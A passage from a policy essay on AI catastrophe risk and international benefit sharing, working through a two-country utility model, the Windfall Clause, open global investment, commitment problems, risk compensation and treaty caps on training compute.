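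The physicists did not have to hurry, though. A delay would have held up their research, but no country would have gained power over others by finishing first. CERN had time to commission reviews in 2003 and 2008, and to start the LHC at low energy. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) later carried out a similar analysis for a more powerful collider that was still only a proposal, in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV*.

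### What carries over to AI

AI has no equivalent of cosmic rays, because superintelligence has never occurred in nature and there are no past trials from which to calculate a limit on the risk. Experience with today's models is some evidence about slightly stronger ones, as RHIC's data were for the LHC, but a model that can escape human control may behave differently from one that can't.

The worry about tiny probabilities hardly applies to AI. If an expert puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10%, a small chance that the reasoning is flawed barely changes the figure. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) similarly argues that the objection that fear of tiny risks would forbid almost everything fails for AI, because the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are "very far from tiny".

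Ord and colleagues' formula also applies when an AI company claims to have made its system safe. Suppose the company calculates a one-in-a-million risk, but there is a 10% chance that its argument is flawed and a 5% risk of catastrophe if it is. The overall risk is then about 0.5%, or 5,000 times the company's figure. Outside checks can lower the chance of a flaw, but under the White House accord each company hires its own auditor, much as the laboratories chose their own reviewers. An auditor who found a serious error would also be asking for a delay, and the company could lose its lead as a result.

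## Commitments to share AI's benefits across borders

AI's gains may not reach other countries as freely as the results of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) did. A developer nation that keeps those gains will accept far more risk than would be best for the world. Benefit sharing is the most direct remedy, but it is difficult because the nation has to share the gains after it already has them.

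### What a transfer does to the two limits

In the two-country example with γ at 1, a successful AI raises each citizen's consumption from 1 to 10. If nobody abroad gains, the national limit is 27.7% and the global limit is 1.9%. The nation could instead promise to give 20% of its gain to people abroad, split equally among them.

Each citizen gains 9 and gives up 1.8, so their consumption rises from 1 to 8.2. There are 24 people abroad for every citizen, so each person abroad receives 0.075, raising their consumption from 0.25 to 0.325. A citizen's utility rises by log 8.2, or 2.10, so the national limit is 2.10 / 8.10, or 26.0%. A person abroad gains log 1.3, or 0.26. The world average gain is 0.336, so the global limit is 0.336 / (0.336 + 4.669), or 6.7%.

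| Share of the gain given away | Citizens' consumption | Consumption abroad | National limit | Global limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.25 | 27.7% | 1.9% |
| 20% | 8.2 | 0.33 | 26.0% | 6.7% |
| 50% | 5.5 | 0.44 | 22.1% | 11.5% |
| 80% | 2.8 | 0.55 | 14.6% | 14.6% |

Sharing AI's benefits narrows the gap between the risk a leading nation would accept and the risk that would be best for the world, mainly by making the gamble better for people abroad. It hardly makes the nation more cautious, because a person who is eight times richer has almost as much utility as one who is ten times richer. If the actual risk were 20%, the nation would go ahead even after promising half its gain to other countries, and a planner acting for the whole world would still object. The nation and the planner would accept the same maximum risk only if the nation gave up about 80% of its gain.

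A larger gain makes sharing more effective. If AI raised citizens' consumption a hundredfold, giving away 20% would lift the global limit from 3.8% to 25.2%, and the national limit would stay above 42%. With γ at 2 and a tenfold gain, giving away just over 8% is enough to close the gap between the two limits, but that result depends on the implausibly low value that the formula then places on poorer people's lives.

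### The Windfall Clause

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies pledge part of their future profits before any of them has a serious prospect of earning them. The pledge would cover only profits so large that a company could not earn them without a fundamental breakthrough. Like income tax, the rate would rise in bands. The bands depend on the company's profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year:

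| Profits as a share of gross world product | Share of profits in this band that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In one example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. It owes $488 billion a year, a little under 10% of that profit and about $60 for each person alive today.

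The expected cost to a company signing in 2019 would have been low. O'Keefe and colleagues put it at $649 million, assuming a 1% chance that the company would ever earn such profits and a discount rate of about 10% a year. That is about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. If payments start in 2060 and the discount rate is exactly 10%, the expected cost is nearer $1.1 billion, which is still low. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American courts would probably allow the pledge for the same reason that they allow stock options, which are cheap when a company grants them and can become very valuable later.

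The bands apply to each company separately, so the share owed depends on how many companies divide the market. If one company captured the whole American gain in the two-country example, it would owe about 44% of it. Ten equal companies would owe about 17%. If all the money went abroad, the global limit would be about 11% with one company and 6% with ten.

Governments could tax the profits instead, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that this might be better. They prefer the pledge partly because it needs only companies' agreement, and partly because taxes mostly stay in the country that collects them. They also worry that companies would use accounting tricks to avoid paying, and admit that the Clause alone probably can't stop a company that deliberately breaks its pledge.

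### Computing power, access or money

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, compare three things that a developer nation or its companies could share:

- **Resources for building AI.** Governments could pool computing power and allot time on it, much as countries pooled money for particle physics at CERN, or they could subsidise cloud computing. Chips are of limited use without engineers and data, and reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there in 2022.
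- **Access to finished systems.** Developers could release models openly or charge less in poor countries. In early 2025, a moderate amount of use by a software developer cost about $18 a month, or 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Prices were falling quickly, however, and customers in rich countries could disguise their location to get the lower price.
- **Money.** Companies could pay people directly, governments could tax AI profits and raise foreign aid, or an international fund could buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends.

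Money is the closest match to the transfer in the example, and people can spend it on whatever they need most. But it is also the form of sharing that companies and voters have the least reason to support. Access to AI costs the developer less and may win it customers, so governments are more likely to offer it, but a person who can't afford food or electricity gains little from a cheaper chatbot.

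Dennis and colleagues also consider whether commitments are needed at all, since market forces may spread AI without them. Judging by the diffusion record described earlier, access may well spread quickly, but heavy use and income are less likely to follow without transfers to supply them.

### Selling shares to the rest of the world

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, suggests that companies developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) sell shares to people, pension funds and governments everywhere, including rivals of the United States, so that foreigners can buy part of the gain in advance. He suggests a high cap on any one country's holdings, such as 20%. The American government would still set safety rules, but would promise not to nationalise the companies, tax them punitively or force foreign shareholders to sell.

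He compares this with an AGI project owned by the American government, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's people. He measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone owns the same amount, to 1, when one person owns everything. The coefficient would be about 0.96 for the government project, even if every American had an equal stake, and 0.90 to 0.92 for the current distribution of shareholding.

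Foreign-held shares would help most people abroad only a little. Suppose that a tenth of people abroad already live as well as Americans and own all of these shares, while average consumption abroad stays at 0.25. If the shares brought in 20% of the American gain, the global limit would rise to only about 3%, rather than the 6.7% reached when everyone abroad receives an equal amount. Bostrom concedes that people in poorer countries would have little influence, but thinks they would probably have even less under most realistic alternatives. Governments and charities could buy shares for them.

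Foreigners also have to pay for their shares, and if the price already reflects the chance of enormous profits, they are making a fair bet rather than receiving a gift. The bet is still useful as insurance, because it pays out when their own work may have lost its value. Bostrom hopes that owning shares would also make rivals slightly less eager to race, though not enough today for them to abandon their own projects. In Tan's model of a race, even a guaranteed 25% of the prize hardly reduces the incentive to go first.

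### What governments and companies have offered

Actual offers are far smaller than these proposals. According to Dennis and colleagues, the United States pledged $100 million in 2024 for AI training and access in developing countries. That is a little over one cent for each person outside the United States. The US export bank authorised nearly $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023 to help other countries buy American AI. China's Global AI Governance Initiative lists shared benefits among its principles and includes help with infrastructure.

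At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments and companies to make AI benefit every country (Global Issues, *Guterres*, 2026). Delegates warned that a divided AI market could isolate emerging economies (Chen, *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*, 2026).

The most specific offers from companies so far are to Americans. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund and faster social safety-net programmes (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era*, 2026). It has also proposed giving the US government 5% of the company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, says this would give Americans more of AI's future gains, while commentators in CFR's *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* raise the possibility that he wants political allies.

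Sharing AI's gains at home can widen the gap between the national and global limits. In an earlier example, AI made company owners 4.5 times richer and other households 25% poorer, so the national limit was zero. If the government spread the same total so that every citizen's consumption rose by 50%, the national limit would be 6.3%. If people abroad gained nothing, a global planner would accept only about 0.3%.

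Researchers have suggested institutions that would share AI's benefits more widely. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) discusses a "Windfall Trust" that would hold a percentage of AI's returns for all living people. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) uses the World Trade Organization's technology transfer rules as a model for moving computing power, algorithms and data to poorer countries under controls. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* models the project on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation. The project's members would include the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with countries essential to making chips, such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so ownership would spread among rich countries first.

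### Why the winner might not pay

Countries can most easily promise to share AI's benefits before anyone knows which of them will win the race to develop it. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, point out that extra wealth is worth less to people who are already rich, so most countries should want a kind of insurance in which the winner pays the losers.

Suppose two equal countries each have an even chance of winning a tenfold increase in consumption, and the loser gains nothing. Each has an expected utility gain of 1.15. If they agree in advance to split the gain equally, each is certain to consume 5.5 times as much as now, a utility gain of 1.70. But once one country has won, keeping the agreement lowers its utility gain from 2.30 to 1.70, so it has an incentive to break the agreement.

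People abroad should discount the promise accordingly. If there is only a 50% chance that the developer nation will honour a 20% transfer, the global limit is 4.4% instead of 6.7%. Four ways of binding the developer have different weaknesses:

| Commitment | Why the developer might keep it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Shares sold in advance | Its own investors want it to respect property rights | It nationalises the company or taxes the profits away |
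| Escrow | It loses a deposit if it breaks the promise | No deposit available today is large enough |
| Treaty | It fears sanctions and a loss of trust | It becomes too powerful to punish |
| Access in stages | It wants something from the other side at each stage | It stops when it needs nothing more |

In an escrow arrangement, a neutral third party holds something valuable and hands it over if the owner breaks its word. A nation doesn't yet have the wealth to back a 20% transfer this way, because the transfer would cost each citizen 1.8 times as much each year as an American now consumes. It could instead deposit shares in its AI companies, whose value would grow with the amount promised. This form of escrow is very close to advance equity.

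Advance equity is the strongest of the four because foreigners already own their claim when the AI succeeds, so the developer would have to take it away from them. Bostrom wants to make that harder by placing many of the company's data centres in other countries, which could seize them if the United States broke the agreement. Several governments might also hold electronic keys that could switch off the hardware if enough of them agreed. These threats would be weaker if the American government kept the best models and most of the chips at home, which its security officials would probably demand.

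Treaties rely on punishment. To deter the nation from cancelling a 20% transfer, other countries would have to be able to cut at least 18% from what it would consume after cancelling. A trade boycott might do that today to a country that depends on imports, but it would have much less effect on one whose AI can make the same goods.

Providing access in stages works while each side still needs the other. A developer might supply better models each year as its partners adopt its safety rules or refuse to sell chips to the developer's rival. Dennis and colleagues favour controlled access because the provider can limit misuse and cut people off, but this control also lets the provider suddenly break its promise. Access can end very quickly, as it did when American export controls cut off one of Anthropic's models worldwide in 2026. Openly releasing a model is much harder to reverse, which makes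 it a more believable promise but also a more dangerous one.

Foreign aid shows what rich countries deliver in practice. The United Nations has long asked them to give 0.7% of national income, but Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 OECD countries gave more than that in 2023. Even full compliance would make little difference in the example. If the developer nation gave 0.7% of its consumption after a tenfold rise, all of it new money, the global limit would rise from 1.9% to 2.2%.

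Companies' voluntary limits have also come under pressure. OpenAI began with a cap on investors' returns and planned to pass anything above it to a non-profit organisation, but by early 2025 it was reportedly preparing to drop that model to attract investors. In 2023 AI companies promised the White House to support research on problems such as climate change and early cancer detection. They named no amount, which makes the promise hard to break and gives other countries little to count on. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) had to distinguish such support from selling services to organisations that work on those problems.

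### Paying people to accept a risk

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn argue for sharing AI's benefits on grounds of fairness. They imagine a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If superintelligence could kill everyone, she bears the risk without agreeing to it, and so should receive a fair share of the benefits if all goes well. They generalise this into a "Risk Compensation Principle", under which governments should consider compensating people for exposure to a risk, especially when nobody could compensate them for the harm itself.

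The table uses the two-country example to show how much a person abroad would have to gain from a successful AI to be no worse off, in expectation, than if nobody had built it.

| Catastrophe risk | Rise in consumption needed abroad | Cost as a share of the developer nation's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 3% |
| 5% | 27% | 18% |
| 10% | 67% | 45% |
| 15% | 126% | 84% |

No deal is possible at a 15% risk, because the nation would have to give away 84% of its gain and would then accept only a 13% risk itself. The highest risk that both groups would accept, whatever the transfer between them, is just under 15%. That is about half of what the nation would accept if it kept its whole gain and decided alone.

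If payments come only after AI succeeds, no one receives them in the event of extinction, the outcome people most need protection against. A developer that expects to be dead in that case also loses nothing by promising more. Payments could start now instead, but to compensate people abroad for even a 1% risk, Americans would have to give up about 29% of their current consumption until the AI's gains arrived. Compensation is more feasible for smaller disasters, because survivors could receive it if the developer still had the money and a court or treaty could make it pay.

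Bostrom and colleagues caution that a company may abandon projects that would be good for everyone if it has to pay for the risks it imposes on others but can't collect for the benefits it brings them. A sensible charge for risk would therefore count the gains foreigners get from cheaper goods and medicines as part of the payment.

Accepting money is weak evidence of consent. If the developer will go ahead whatever other countries say, a poor country is better off taking any payment than refusing it, even when it thinks the risk is far too high. Its government might also keep the money instead of passing it on to its people. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful countries could use benefit sharing to pressure poorer ones into supporting policies they would otherwise oppose. For the payment to count as agreement, the countries receiving it would need the power to say no to the development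 itself.

### When sharing adds to the danger

Sharing computing power and advanced models might help someone build a weapon, while sharing cash doesn't. Dennis and colleagues fear that wider access would make attacks with engineered pathogens or computer viruses more likely, and that having more companies at the frontier would increase the pressure to skip safety tests. Helping a rival that is slightly behind can be particularly risky, because a country with little hope of winning might join the race once it thinks it has a chance.

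The added risk need not outweigh the gain for people abroad. If a 20% transfer took the form of access and raised the catastrophe risk from 10% to less than 14.8%, they would be better off than with a 10% risk and no transfer, but still worse off than if nobody had built the AI. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines redistribution and technology transfer with rules against the spread of dangerous capabilities. Selling finished services, such as disease diagnosis, is one way to share the gains without sharing the means to build something more dangerous.

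### Access in return for a cap on risk

A transfer makes a given risk easier to accept, while a cap reduces the risk. Suppose the developer would run a 15% risk without a cap and a 5% risk with one. The next table gives the expected utility of a person abroad, which is 4.61 if nobody builds the AI.

| | 15% risk | 5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 3.92 | 4.38 |
| 20% of the gain shared | 4.14 | 4.63 |

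The cap helps people abroad more than the transfer does. For a transfer to help them as much, the developer would have to share about 48% of its gain at the higher risk. People abroad end up better off than they are now only with both the cap and the transfer, and then only slightly.

The developer's citizens would also benefit. Their expected utility is 7.06 with a 15% risk and no sharing, and 7.70 with a 5% risk and 20% shared. At a 3% discount rate, they should prefer the second arrangement even if it delayed the AI by more than 15 years. A rival that refuses the cap could destroy this advantage, so the agreement has to include every country that could build the AI first.

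Most proposals put conditions on the countries that receive the benefits. Dennis and colleagues, for example, describe an arrangement in which a group led by the United States would share AI with countries that agree to develop it safely and keep high-risk models from outsiders. They compare it to "Atoms for Peace", the American programme that promoted civilian nuclear technology while trying to limit its dangers. Such an arrangement could prevent new dangers elsewhere, but it wouldn't limit the risk that the leading developer takes. To bring the risk the leading nation would accept closer to what would be best for the world, the conditions have to bind the developer too.

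*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out an agreement in stages. The United States, China and other countries would begin by monitoring AI and sharing information, then make commitments on safety and development. They would pool resources so that countries could benefit from AI without paying for their own programmes. This would give those countries a reason to stay out of the AI race, and the United States and China would accept limits as well.

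A treaty can't directly cap the probability of catastrophe, because nobody can measure it. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose limiting the computing power used to train a model, which inspectors can measure. Above a threshold, auditors would examine the model and the developer's security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes could order a pause if the risk was unacceptable. The thresholds in the treaty proposals that the paper reviews range from 10^21 to 10^25 arithmetic operations, a 10,000-fold difference. Any threshold would need regular revision as developers learned to train equally capable models with less computing power.

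Tests of the models would not settle the matter either. The UK's AI safety institute said in 2024 that its evaluations could not certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues describe a disagreement about how to respond. Some want tests that would convince policymakers that a model is dangerous enough to stop, while others want developers to prove that a model is safe before they continue. The second rule better protects people abroad, who will receive at most part of the gain, because when safety is in doubt the developer has to wait, instead of everybody else being exposed to the risk.

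Even an agreed cap needs inspectors who can tell whether the developer is obeying it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could make believable promises about its use of powerful AI, and lists verifying claims about AI systems among the unsolved technical problems. It also warns that other countries might make unreasonable demands, and suggests concentrating on commitments such as respect for their sovereignty. A country that accepted access on these terms would have to trust, without yet being able to check, that the systems stayed under the cap and that its access would continue once the developer no longer needed its cooperation.
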